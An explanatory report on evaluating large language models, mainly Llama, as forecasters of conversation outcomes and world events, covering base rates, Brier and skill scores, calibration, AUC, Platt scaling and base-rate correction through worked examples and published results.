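# Do fine-tuning and uncertainty-aware prompting make Llama models better forecasters? Base rates, calibration and Brier scores

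## Forecasts, base rates and the models tested

Judgemental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event from reading and general knowledge instead of a statistical model of past numbers. Researchers now use large language models as well as people for this. Many of their experiments use Llama, a family of models that Meta has released for anyone to download, because researchers can train the models further on past events and check whether their forecasts improve.

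A typical case comes from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One editor demanded to know why someone had sent them a message about David. Another replied that the article was about a non-notable person and that they had marked it for deletion. The first editor, now angrier, asked why the message had gone to them "of all people" and whether the other editor liked blaming them. The transcript stops there, and the forecasting question is whether a personal attack will follow.

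Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) put this question to several models in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*. They published the models' answers for this discussion and two others, one about an article's "Azeri section" and one in which an editor apologised for giving offence but still wanted an article removed.

| Forecast of a personal attack | Message about David | Azeri section | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
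| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| The same, fine-tuned, token-probability forecast | 72% | 27% | 28% |
| The same, fine-tuned, stated forecast | 64% | 66% | 56% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 60% | 25% | 30% |
| What happened | attack | attack | no attack |

On the first discussion alone, the fine-tuned models look better than the original, but a model that gave 72% to every discussion would look just as good there. The small untuned Llama gave its highest forecast to the one discussion that stayed civil.

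### Two kinds of question

In some experiments, the models predict how a conversation between people will end. In others, they answer questions about world events, like those on public forecasting and betting websites.

For conversations, Sicilia and colleagues drew on eight existing collections. Two concern personal attacks, on Wikipedia and on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The remaining six ask about:

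- the deletion of a Wikipedia article;
- the best deal for a buyer on the classifieds site Craigslist;
- a deal between two people allocating items;
- the satisfaction of two people sharing out camping provisions;
- a donation to charity;
- a win for the petitioner in court.

The item negotiations average five turns and the court hearings average 218. The researchers cut each conversation at a random point, always showing the model at least two turns and never the last one.

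The attack questions have an artificial base rate. The base rate is the share of questions in a set that resolve "yes", which here means the share of discussions that end in an attack. Zhang, Chang and colleagues built the Wikipedia collection for *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), which cites an estimate that about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. To find enough attacks, they ran an automatic toxicity classifier over the talk pages. Crowdworkers then read the candidates, and the researchers kept the 14% in which all three readers saw a personal attack at the end. They paired each of these with a civil conversation from the same talk page and discarded those they could not pair.

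The pairing stops a model from scoring well just by associating religion and politics with quarrels. It also fixes the base rate at 50%. People reach 72% accuracy on this task, compared with 50% for guessing. The first version had 1,270 conversations. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) used a later version with 4,188, along with a balanced set of 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, where a moderator's removal of a rude or hostile comment marks the attack. A model whose forecasts average 50% matches the base rate in these datasets but would raise far too many alarms on a live forum, where attacks are rarer.

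Questions about world events need more careful wording. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) defines an event question by the event, the criterion for resolving it and the resolution date. The forecaster may use only information available before the forecast. Two common sources of questions are Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and Polymarket, where they trade on outcomes. These sites carry questions like "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?" *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen et al., 2024), a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, began with 722 from Metaculus and 915 from Polymarket. It also generates questions from data series, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

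Until a market question resolves, Karger and colleagues score a forecast by how close it is to the crowd's forecast from the day before. Once the question resolves, they score the forecast against the actual outcome instead.

The two kinds of question test different abilities. Most of the evidence about a quarrel is in the transcript, whereas a forecast about an election depends on news that the model may lack. A model's training data may also already contain the answer to a forecasting question, which Karger and colleagues avoid by using only questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are submitted. Researchers set the base rates when they pair conversations, but on a forecasting site the base rates depend on what people choose to ask and how they phrase it. For example, "Will the law pass by June?" and "Will the law fail to pass by June?" have opposite base rates.

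### Llama and other open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers inside the network that are set by training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, read its internal probabilities and train it further. Sicilia and colleagues could do all of this with Llama 2, but they collected only written answers from GPT-4.

This report covers four Llama generations. Llama 2 was released in 2023, and Sicilia and colleagues used its chat versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Llama 3.1 followed in 2024, with versions of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 added smaller models later that year. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, with 109 and 400 billion parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network, here 17 billion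 parameters, to process each piece of text.

Meta's newer models are called Muse. The company launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, and when VentureBeat asked about Llama's future, a spokesperson said only that the current Llama models would remain available. Meta later released open-weight models under the Muse name. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) described the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer in August, and *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model in October. Most Llama forecasting experiments therefore concern older and much smaller models. Their absolute scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the problem of interpreting an improvement is the same.

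Llama models come in base and instruction-tuned versions. A base model is trained to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to answer requests, often using people's preferences between answers. This further training may affect forecasts of unpleasant events. Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors*, suspect that training a model to avoid harm also makes it less likely to predict harm, though they could not confirm this without access to the training data. If they are right, forecasts of attacks would tend to be too low in general, even in conversations where the model correctly identifies the warning signs.

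### Prompts and fine-tuning

The easiest way to change a forecast is to change the prompt, which leaves the model's weights the same. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Sicilia and Alikhani used the phrase "Let's think step by step" and a limit of 100 words. The model answered yes or no in their ordinary version, and gave a number from 1 ("not likely at all") to 10 ("almost certainly") in their uncertainty-aware version.

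A number that the model writes in its answer is a stated forecast. Researchers can also skip the writing and look at the scores the network assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Tran and colleagues turn these into a token-probability forecast:

P(yes) = e^(score for Yes) / (e^(score for Yes) + e^(score for No))

If "Yes" scores one point higher than "No", the forecast is e/(e + 1), or 73%.

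Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, using questions whose outcomes are already known. In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers show the model a conversation and the right answer, and adjust the weights to make that answer more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If an attack occurs, the penalty is −ln 0.72 = 0.33 for a forecast of 72% and 1.31 for a forecast of 27%.

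This does not carry over directly to stated forecasts, because a program has to extract the number from the model's text, and the training procedure cannot trace the effect of a small change in the weights through that step. Reinforcement learning on outcomes avoids this problem. The written forecasts often come from the model itself. The real outcome determines each forecast's reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Sicilia and colleagues used the negative of the same logarithmic penalty as the reward, and took many of the trial forecasts from sources other than the model being trained.

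Both methods usually rely on low-rank adapters, or LoRA, which freeze the original weights and train only a pair of thin matrices for each large one, adding their product to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while its rank-32 adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144, or about 1.6% as many. Sicilia and colleagues used rank 32 and Tran and colleagues used rank 64, both with the frozen weights compressed to four bits each. Sicilia and colleagues took a night to train one model on four graphics cards.

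A model can improve its score under these procedures without learning the signs of a coming quarrel. Suppose 30% of the training questions resolve "yes" and the model starts with forecasts around 50%. It can reduce its average penalty by lowering every forecast, which is much easier to learn than those signs.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

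A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a model that answers 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25 on any set. At a base rate of 30%, a constant forecast of 30% does better:

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

More generally, a constant forecast p has a Brier score of (p − b)² + b(1 − b) on a set with base rate b. The score is lowest when p equals b, which leaves b(1 − b). That is 0.25 at a base rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% and 0.0099 at 1%. A Brier score of 0.15 would therefore be very good on the paired Wikipedia discussions but very poor on a set where one discussion in a hundred turns hostile.

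For this reason, Sicilia and colleagues often report a Brier skill score, the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of a reference such as the constant forecast. A Brier score of 0.189 against a reference score of 0.21 gives a skill score of 1 − 0.189/0.21 = 10%.

A model is well calibrated if its forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gives 70% to 50 questions, about 35 of them should resolve "yes". Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between forecast and outcome frequency, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 20% to 60 questions, and 30% of them resolve "yes". It gives 80% to another 40, and 65% of those resolve "yes". Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

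It is easy to get a low ECE by always forecasting the base rate. All the forecasts then fall into one group, where the average forecast equals the observed frequency, so the ECE is zero. But these forecasts are useless to a moderator who has to decide which discussion to watch. Sicilia and colleagues prefer the Brier score because it also rewards forecasts that vary with the case.

Many studies report accuracy instead, which requires a threshold, the probability above which a forecast counts as "yes". A forecast of 60% is a "yes" at a threshold of 50% and a "no" at 65%. Sicilia and Alikhani counted anything above 5 on the scale from 1 to 10 as a predicted attack. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the model. Tran and colleagues raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Reddit discussions from 66.5% to 70.0% by tuning the threshold alone. A model that readily answers "yes"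 can also have misleadingly high recall, the share of real attacks that it catches. In *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025), GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, labelled 73.6% of the balanced Wikipedia conversations as heading for an attack.

The three discussions at the start are too few to rank any models, but they show that a Brier score can improve without the model getting better at telling discussions apart. The fine-tuned Llama's token-probability forecasts of 72%, 27% and 28% have a Brier score of 0.230. Adding ten percentage points to each improves the score to 0.191, because two of the three discussions ended badly. The forecasts are still almost the same for the Azeri dispute, which ended in an attack, and the apology, which did not.

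Any improvement after a new prompt or fine-tuning could likewise come from the model shifting all its answers rather than learning to tell the cases apart.

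## How to tell a better forecast from a shifted one

Suppose a model reads 100 online discussions, 30 of which end in a personal attack. It labels 50 of them "tense" and the other 50 "calm", then gives each tense discussion a 60% chance of an attack and each calm one 40%. Attacks end 20 of the tense discussions (40%) and 10 of the calm ones (20%). The model can distinguish higher-risk discussions from lower-risk ones, because attacks are twice as common in the tense group, but its forecasts are 20 percentage points too high for both groups.

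After fine-tuning, the model still puts the same discussions in each group but lowers every forecast by 20 percentage points, to 40% and 20%. This shift alone improves its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20 and raises its accuracy at a 50% threshold from 60% to 70%.

A better-informed model might sort the discussions differently, with 25 attacks in its tense group and only 5 in its calm group. If it forecasts 50% for the tense group and 10% for the calm one, its Brier score is 0.17, a real improvement. Its accuracy is still 70%, the same as answering "no" every time.

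Several checks can separate these two kinds of improvement. The simplest needs only the base rate.

### The constant forecast and the skill score

A constant forecast of 30%, which ignores the text, scores 0.21 on these discussions. The original model scores 0.24, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50% but worse than the constant 30%. Its skill score against the constant 30% forecast is 1 − 0.24/0.21 = −14%. Lowering its forecasts raises the skill score to +5%, and the better-informed model reaches +19%. Sicilia and colleagues interpret this skill score as the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, like R² in a regression.

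Comparing raw Brier scores from different sets of questions can rank forecasters in the wrong order. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, a paper on evaluating people's forecasts, imagines two diagnosticians. A scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have the disease, and B scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.09 on A's patients and 0.2475 on B's, so A did worse than that constant forecast and B did slightly better, even though A's raw score is lower.

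Real models can fail this check too. For *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), Li, Li and Cong built a benchmark called Resolved Market Forecasting from 3,000 yes/no questions that had already resolved on Polymarket. The models saw only the question, without news or market prices. None of them was a Llama, but two were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, the Brier scores imply these skill scores:

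| Forecaster | Brier score | 95% interval | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip (always 50%) | 0.250 | | −16% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.234 | 0.222 to 0.246 | −8% |
| Constant forecast | 0.216 | | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.210 | 0.200 to 0.220 | +3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.183 | 0.173 to 0.193 | +15% |

The smaller Qwen model beats a coin flip but does worse than the constant forecast, so a study that compared it only with a coin flip could have reported a success. The constant forecast's score of 0.216 implies a base rate of about 32%, if fewer than half of the questions resolved "yes". At that base rate, answering 45% to every question would have matched the model's score.

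The interval for the larger Qwen model includes 0.216, so these data do not show that it beats the constant forecast. It beats the smaller model by 0.024 on the same questions. It may judge the individual questions better, or its forecasts may just have a better overall level. Li and colleagues published a breakdown that would help to settle this, but only for Claude Opus.

Researchers calculate the constant forecast from the outcomes of the questions they are scoring, so it uses information that real forecasters don't have. Yates points out that knowing a base rate in advance takes knowledge too. A banker, for example, has a good idea of how many personal loans end in default, but most people don't. A model that loses to the constant forecast may therefore still be good at separating the questions by outcome, as the original model is in the worked example.

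When a test mixes several kinds of question, each kind needs its own constant forecast, because a single one for all of them is too easy to beat. Suppose the 50 "tense" discussions were really bargaining sessions and the 50 "calm" ones were appeals for charity, with "yes" rates of 40% and 20%. A model could get the 5% skill score by knowing those two rates, without reading any of the conversations.

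### Measuring the level shift

The skill score gives the size of an improvement but not its source. Yates splits the Brier score into four terms that help with this:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (m − b)² + Var(p) − 2Cov(p, y)

Here b is the base rate, m is the average forecast, p stands for the individual forecasts and y for the outcomes.

- b(1 − b) is the score of the constant forecast. It depends only on the questions.
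- (m − b)² is the error in the overall level of the forecasts.
- Var(p) is the variance of the forecasts, or their average squared distance from their own average.
- Cov(p, y) is the covariance of forecasts and outcomes. It equals b(1 − b) times the gap between the average forecast for "yes" questions and the average forecast for "no" questions.

The formula follows because the mean square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. For the forecast error p − y, this is Var(p − y) + (m − b)². The first term expands to Var(p) + Var(y) − 2Cov(p, y), and Var(y) is b(1 − b) because y is either 0 or 1.

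In the example, the original model gives an average of 53.3% to the discussions that end in an attack and 48.6% to the others. The gap of 4.8 points, multiplied by 0.21, gives a covariance of 0.01. The full calculations are:

- original forecasts: 0.21 + 0.04 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.24
- lowered forecasts: 0.21 + 0 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.20
- better-informed model: 0.21 + 0 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.17

Lowering the forecasts removes the level error of 0.04 and changes nothing else, because shifting every forecast by the same amount affects neither their spread nor the gap between "yes" and "no" questions. The better-informed model also has no level error, but its covariance, which Yates calls "the heart of forecasting skill", is four times as large.

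Reporting m − b alongside the level error shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low, which the level error can't show because it is a square. For the original model, m − b is +20 points. According to Yates, a large gap may arise because the forecaster doesn't know how common the event is, or because they habitually answer too high or too low. If safety training makes Llama reluctant to predict attacks, that would be a habit of answering too low.

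A change in the last two terms is harder to interpret. Suppose another version of the model keeps the original groups but forecasts 60% for the tense discussions and 0% for the calm ones. Its average forecast of 30% is correct, so it has no level error, but it is overconfident and scores 0.21 + 0 + 0.09 − 0.06 = 0.24, the same as the original. Pulling its forecasts back to 40% and 20% would improve the score to 0.20, again without sorting the discussions any better.

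The correlation between forecasts and outcomes helps here because it stays the same when forecasts are shifted by a fixed amount or stretched around their average. In the example, it is 0.22 for each of the original, lowered and overconfident forecasts, and 0.44 for the better-informed model. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) builds the correlation into the formula and adds a separate term for the difference in spread between forecasts and outcomes. This term is zero only when forecasts vary as much as outcomes, which is right for a forecaster with perfect foresight but too much for anyone else. It is 0.03 for the overconfident forecasts and 0.13 for the well-calibrated lowered ones, so a smaller spread term does not by itself mean a better forecast.

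### Calibration and resolution

Another way to split the score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, groups the questions by the forecast they received. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters, write it as:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is again b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. Reliability is the squared gap between the average forecast in a group and how often the event happened in that group, averaged over all questions. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, averaged the same way, and a higher value is better.

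The original model's forecasts are 0.2 too high in both groups, which gives a reliability of 0.04. Its groups have frequencies of 40% and 20%, each 0.1 from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.01. Its Brier score is 0.21 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.24. The overconfident model has the same three values because its forecasts are also off by 0.2 in each group, too high in one and too low in the other. The lowered forecasts have a reliability of zero and the same resolution as the original, 0.01. The better-informed model has a resolution of 0.04.

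In Murphy's split, changing the probability assigned to each group can bring reliability down to zero, but it cannot change how much outcomes differ between groups. It can therefore lower the original model's Brier score to 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20 at best. To reach 0.17, the model would have to sort the discussions into groups whose outcomes differ more. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, describes resolution as the information content of the forecasts and argues that checking calibration alone leaves this out.

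In the Resolved Market Forecasting study, Claude Opus scored 0.207 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.193 on those from mid-2025 onwards. At first sight, it forecast the later events better. Murphy's split gives a different picture:

| | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
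| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The later questions had a more lopsided base rate, which made them easier to score well on. The model's calibration improved, but its ability to separate the questions by outcome fell by more than a quarter.

Because forecasts take many values, researchers usually group similar ones into bins, and the choice of bins can greatly change the result. An example in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses forecasts just below and just above 50%. Suppose a model gives 49% to events that never happen and 51% to an equal number that always do. With two equal-width bins, the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the 50% boundary, and the expected calibration error is 0.49. With three, they all fall in the middle bin, where the average forecast and the frequency of events are both 50%, so the error is zero. Resolution also drops, from its maximum of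 0.25 to zero.

Small bins can also show resolution that is due only to chance. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the usual estimates are biased when the number of questions is limited. If 100 questions each have a 30% chance of "yes" and are divided at random into ten bins of ten, some bins will contain five "yes" outcomes and others only one. The expected measured resolution is about 0.019, although the true resolution is zero. That is almost twice the true resolution of the original model in the worked example.

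Ferro and Fricker offer a correction for the bias, but *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) found that correcting the bias makes the estimates vary more from sample to sample. Pohle avoids the arbitrary boundaries of bins by fitting a smooth curve of outcomes against forecasts. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) describes a version that fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve. Both methods still need enough questions to estimate the curve.

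Expected calibration error alone cannot distinguish between the constant forecast, the lowered forecasts and the better-informed model, because it is zero for all of them. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, warns of this weakness.

As well as tying at zero, a forecaster who knows less can get a lower calibration error than one who knows more. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, under the calibration measures then in use, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. In the paper's example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows and reports every true probability gets an error of at least one third if no two forecasts are equal, because each forecast then forms a group of one, where the observed frequency is either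 0 or 1. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an error close to zero on a large sample. Training a model only to reduce calibration error could therefore push its forecasts towards a single number.

### AUC

AUC measures how well forecasts rank questions, without using bins. It is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" question, counting ties as half. Statisticians also call it the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic.

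Pairing each of the 30 discussions that end in an attack with each of the 70 that don't gives 2,100 pairs. In 20 × 40 = 800 pairs, the original model gives the higher forecast to the discussion that ends in an attack. In another 1,000, both discussions are in the same forecast group, so they tie. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (800 + 500)/2,100 = 0.62. Lowering every forecast by 20 points doesn't change the order of any pair, so the AUC stays at 0.62. The better-informed model has 1,125 correct pairs and 850 ties, which gives an AUC of 0.74.

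| Forecasts (tense / calm) | Brier score | Level error | Reliability | Resolution | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (30% / 30%) | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Original (60% / 40%) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 60% | 0.62 |
| Lowered (40% / 20%) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 70% | 0.62 |
| Overconfident (60% / 0%) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 60% | 0.62 |
| Better-informed (50% / 10%) | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 70% | 0.74 |

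Prati and Johari explain that AUC, unlike the Brier score, does not depend on the base rate. AUC is therefore useful for the Wikipedia discussions, where researchers fixed the base rate at 50%. If the attacks and civil discussions on a live forum resemble those in the collection, the AUC will be the same there, even though attacks are much rarer.

A good AUC does not mean the probabilities are usable. Forecasts of 0.6% and 0.4% would have the same AUC as forecasts of 60% and 40%. AUC also does not show how accurate a model will be at a particular threshold, which is the subject of *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024).

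AUC can also rise in two ways without the model judging individual cases any better. A model that answers only in multiples of ten produces many ties, and a finer scale can break some of them. In a mixed set of questions, a model can improve the overall ranking by raising all its forecasts for bargaining sessions and lowering all its forecasts for charity appeals. Calculating AUC separately for each kind of question removes this second effect.

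### Bias, information and noise

Some of the variation in a model's forecasts is unrelated to the questions. The same model may answer a question with 30% on one attempt and 50% on the next. Suppose the lowered forecasts of 40% and 20% also went up or down by ten points at random. The variance of the forecasts would rise by 0.01 while their covariance with the outcomes stayed the same, so the Brier score would rise from 0.20 to 0.21, erasing the model's whole advantage over the constant forecast. In Murphy's split, half of that increase would appear as worse reliability and half as lower resolution, and neither term would show that noise was the cause.

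Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a statistical model that estimates noise separately from bias and information. They used it to study people in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored for four years. The model treats each outcome as the result of a hidden quantity with a normal distribution. Forecasters have some information about that quantity, but bias shifts all their forecasts in one direction, and noise scatters them in ways unrelated to the outcome. By comparing two sets of forecasts on the same questions, the model estimates how much bias, information and noise each contribute to the difference in Brier score.

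No Llama result of this kind is available, but Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained versions of it by reinforcement learning on resolved questions from the news, each with a different scoring rule as the reward. On 965 new questions, the untrained model scored 0.1861, the version trained on the Brier score scored 0.1648, and the version trained on the logarithmic score scored 0.1653.

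| Estimated reduction in Brier score, as a share of the untrained model's score | Trained on Brier score | Trained on logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Less bias | 5.75% | 6.06% |
| More information | 3.70% | 1.29% |
| Less noise | 0.44% | 2.60% |

For both versions, more than half of the estimated gain came from reduced bias. Their scores were almost the same, but the sources of the remaining gain differed. The version trained on the Brier score used more information about the events, and the version trained on the logarithmic score gave steadier answers.

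The distinction matters because combining several answers can reduce noise without any training. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers from the untrained model instead of a single answer, its Brier score improved from 0.1867 to 0.1788. If we compared one answer from an old model with an average of several from a new one, we would wrongly attribute this improvement to the new model.

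AUC cannot replace this analysis because more information raises it and more noise lowers it, so the two effects can offset each other. When the researchers repeated the training three times for each of the two rewards, the average AUC was 0.7395 for both. The statistical model still estimated that the versions trained on the Brier score had both more information and more noise.

These percentages are estimates that assume a normal distribution. They add up to the improvement the statistical model predicts, which differed from the observed improvement by roughly one to two percentage points. Some components in the table are no larger than that difference, so the large share for bias is more reliable than the small shares for noise.

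### Platt scaling and the threshold

Bias and overconfidence can both be corrected after a model has answered. A common method is Platt scaling, which works on log-odds. The log-odds of a forecast p are ln(p/(1 − p)): zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. In the form that Sicilia and colleagues use, the correction is:

new log-odds = (old log-odds)/τ − β

Applying 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then converts the new log-odds z back to a probability. A positive β lowers every forecast. A τ above 1 pulls forecasts together, and a τ below 1 spreads them out. With τ = 1 and β = 0, the forecasts stay the same. Some papers, including *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), write the same adjustment with a slope of 1/τ and an intercept of −β.

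Researchers fit τ and β to questions with known outcomes. Sicilia and colleagues used about 250 conversations. They call their version "approximate" Platt scaling because they also use it on stated forecasts, which have no underlying network score. For those, the researchers calculate the log-odds from the number the model wrote.

In the worked example, the best fit is τ = 0.83 and β = 0.90, which turns forecasts of 60% and 40% into 40% and 20%. Adjusting the forecasts afterwards with these two numbers has the same effect as fine-tuning.

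Platt scaling cannot change the ranking of the forecasts as long as τ is above zero. To prove this, take any two forecasts with p₁ < p₂, both strictly between 0 and 1:

1. Log-odds rise with probability, so the log-odds of p₁ are lower than those of p₂.
2. Dividing both by the same positive number τ keeps them in that order.
3. Subtracting β from both also keeps them in that order.
4. Probability rises with log-odds, so the new p₁ is still below the new p₂.

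Equal forecasts stay equal for the same reason. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts and on ties, so it cannot change. *CaliPPer* (2026), a paper on AI models for binding prediction, makes the same point.

Scaling can therefore change accuracy only by shifting the effective threshold between "yes" and "no". A scaled forecast is above 50% exactly when its log-odds are above zero. This happens when the original log-odds were above τβ, so the original forecast was above 1/(1 + e^(−τβ)), or about 68% in the example. Applying a 50% threshold to the scaled forecasts gives the same answers as applying a 68% threshold to the original ones. The same argument works for any other threshold.

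Identical answers also mean identical precision, recall and F1. F1 combines the attacks a model catches with its mistakes:

F1 = 2 × correct "yes" answers / (2 × correct "yes" answers + false alarms + missed attacks)

The original model answers "yes" for the 50 tense discussions. It catches 20 attacks, raises 30 false alarms and misses 10 attacks, so its F1 is 40/80 = 0.50. After scaling, no forecast is above 50%, so the model never answers "yes". F1 drops to zero, while accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. Whether scaling looks like an improvement therefore depends on which metric a researcher reports. Lowering the threshold for "yes" to 30% restores the original answers and the F1 of 0.50.

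The proof has practical limits. If the fitted τ is negative, the correction reverses the ranking. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers have to move them slightly towards 50% first. Rounding the results can also create new ties. Fitting a separate τ and β for each kind of question preserves the order within each kind but can change it across the whole set.

Platt scaling leaves AUC unchanged, but equal AUCs don't show that two models differ only by Platt scaling, because the models may still rank individual questions differently.

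### Moving to a different base rate

A model trained on balanced data needs a correction before anyone uses it where the event is rare. If the old base rate is b₁ and the new one is b₂, the correction is:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(b₂/(1 − b₂)) − ln(b₁/(1 − b₁))

This comes from Bayes' theorem, in which the odds of an event are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the particular case. Only the base-rate odds change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives an equivalent method, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

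Suppose a model has learned from discussions of which 50% end in an attack, and a forum wants to use it where the figure is 5%. The old base rate has log-odds of zero and the new one has log-odds of −2.94, so every forecast loses 2.94 on the log-odds scale:

| Forecast at a base rate of 50% | Corrected forecast at 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 72% | 12% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |

The fine-tuned Llama 2's 72% forecast for the discussion about David would become 12%. This is still more than twice the base rate, so the discussion deserves attention, but an attack is no longer the likely outcome. Subtracting 45 percentage points from every forecast would give the wrong answer and turn a forecast of 40% into a negative number.

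The correction is Platt scaling with τ = 1 and β = 2.94, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUC. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that for yes/no questions, this is equivalent to moving the threshold. A moderator who wants a warning only when an attack is more likely than not would have to set the threshold for the uncorrected forecasts at 95%.

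The forum also needs a reasonable estimate of its own base rate. If the true figure were 2% instead of 5%, the forecast of 72% should become 5%, not 12%. The correction also assumes that the forum's attacks and civil discussions look like those in the training data and differ only in proportion. That is doubtful for the Wikipedia collection, because its civil discussions all come from talk pages where an attack also took place, and they may be more heated than ordinary discussions elsewhere. A forum can check the correction by scoring the corrected forecasts on a sample of its own discussions, chosen without regard to how they ended.

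## Choosing the prompt: answer format, stated base rates and forecasting instructions

A user who cannot retrain Llama can change its forecasts by changing the prompt. They can ask for a written percentage instead of using the probability the model assigns to "yes", tell the model how often the event usually happens, or add advice that helps human forecasters. Each of these changes has improved Brier scores in published experiments, often because the average forecast moved closer to how often the events actually happened.

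### Token probabilities and written percentages

Sicilia and colleagues compared both answer formats on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, before any fine-tuning. Each prompt contained the unfinished conversation, a line about the situation (for example, that the speakers are defending their opinions on an issue) and a question about the outcome. For token-probability forecasts, they asked whether the outcome would occur, and for stated forecasts, they asked how likely it was, as a percentage, in that specific conversation.

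The researchers scored up to 550 conversations from each of their eight collections, with and without Platt scaling, and averaged the results so that every collection counted equally.

| Llama 2 70B, untuned, no base rate in the prompt | Brier score | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability forecasts | 0.661 | 0.229 |
| Stated forecasts | 0.250 | 0.220 |

The published skill scores imply that the constant forecast, which ignores the text, has a Brier score of about 0.226 on these conversations. The raw token-probability forecasts score almost three times as high, and lower is better. Platt scaling lowers their score by 0.432, which still leaves them no better than the constant forecast. With the base rate in the prompt as well, the skill score after scaling is −2%. Scaling keeps the forecasts within a collection in the same order, so it did not make Llama any better at telling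 conversations apart.

Averaged over the different set-ups, the token-probability forecasts under-predicted the outcomes by 49.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for the stated forecasts. The Brier score of the token-probability forecasts also stayed at 0.661 whatever base rate the prompt mentioned. Both results are consistent with a model that gives "yes" almost no probability in any conversation.

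How the researchers calculated the probability may be partly responsible. Tran and colleagues compared only the scores for "Yes" and "No", but Sicilia and colleagues divided the probability among every word in the model's vocabulary. With the second method, if a chat model tends to start its reply with another word, "yes" gets a low probability even when "no" gets a lower one. The researchers found that the two calculations differ by only about one percentage point, but they checked this on fine-tuned models, which had already learned to answer "yes" or "no".

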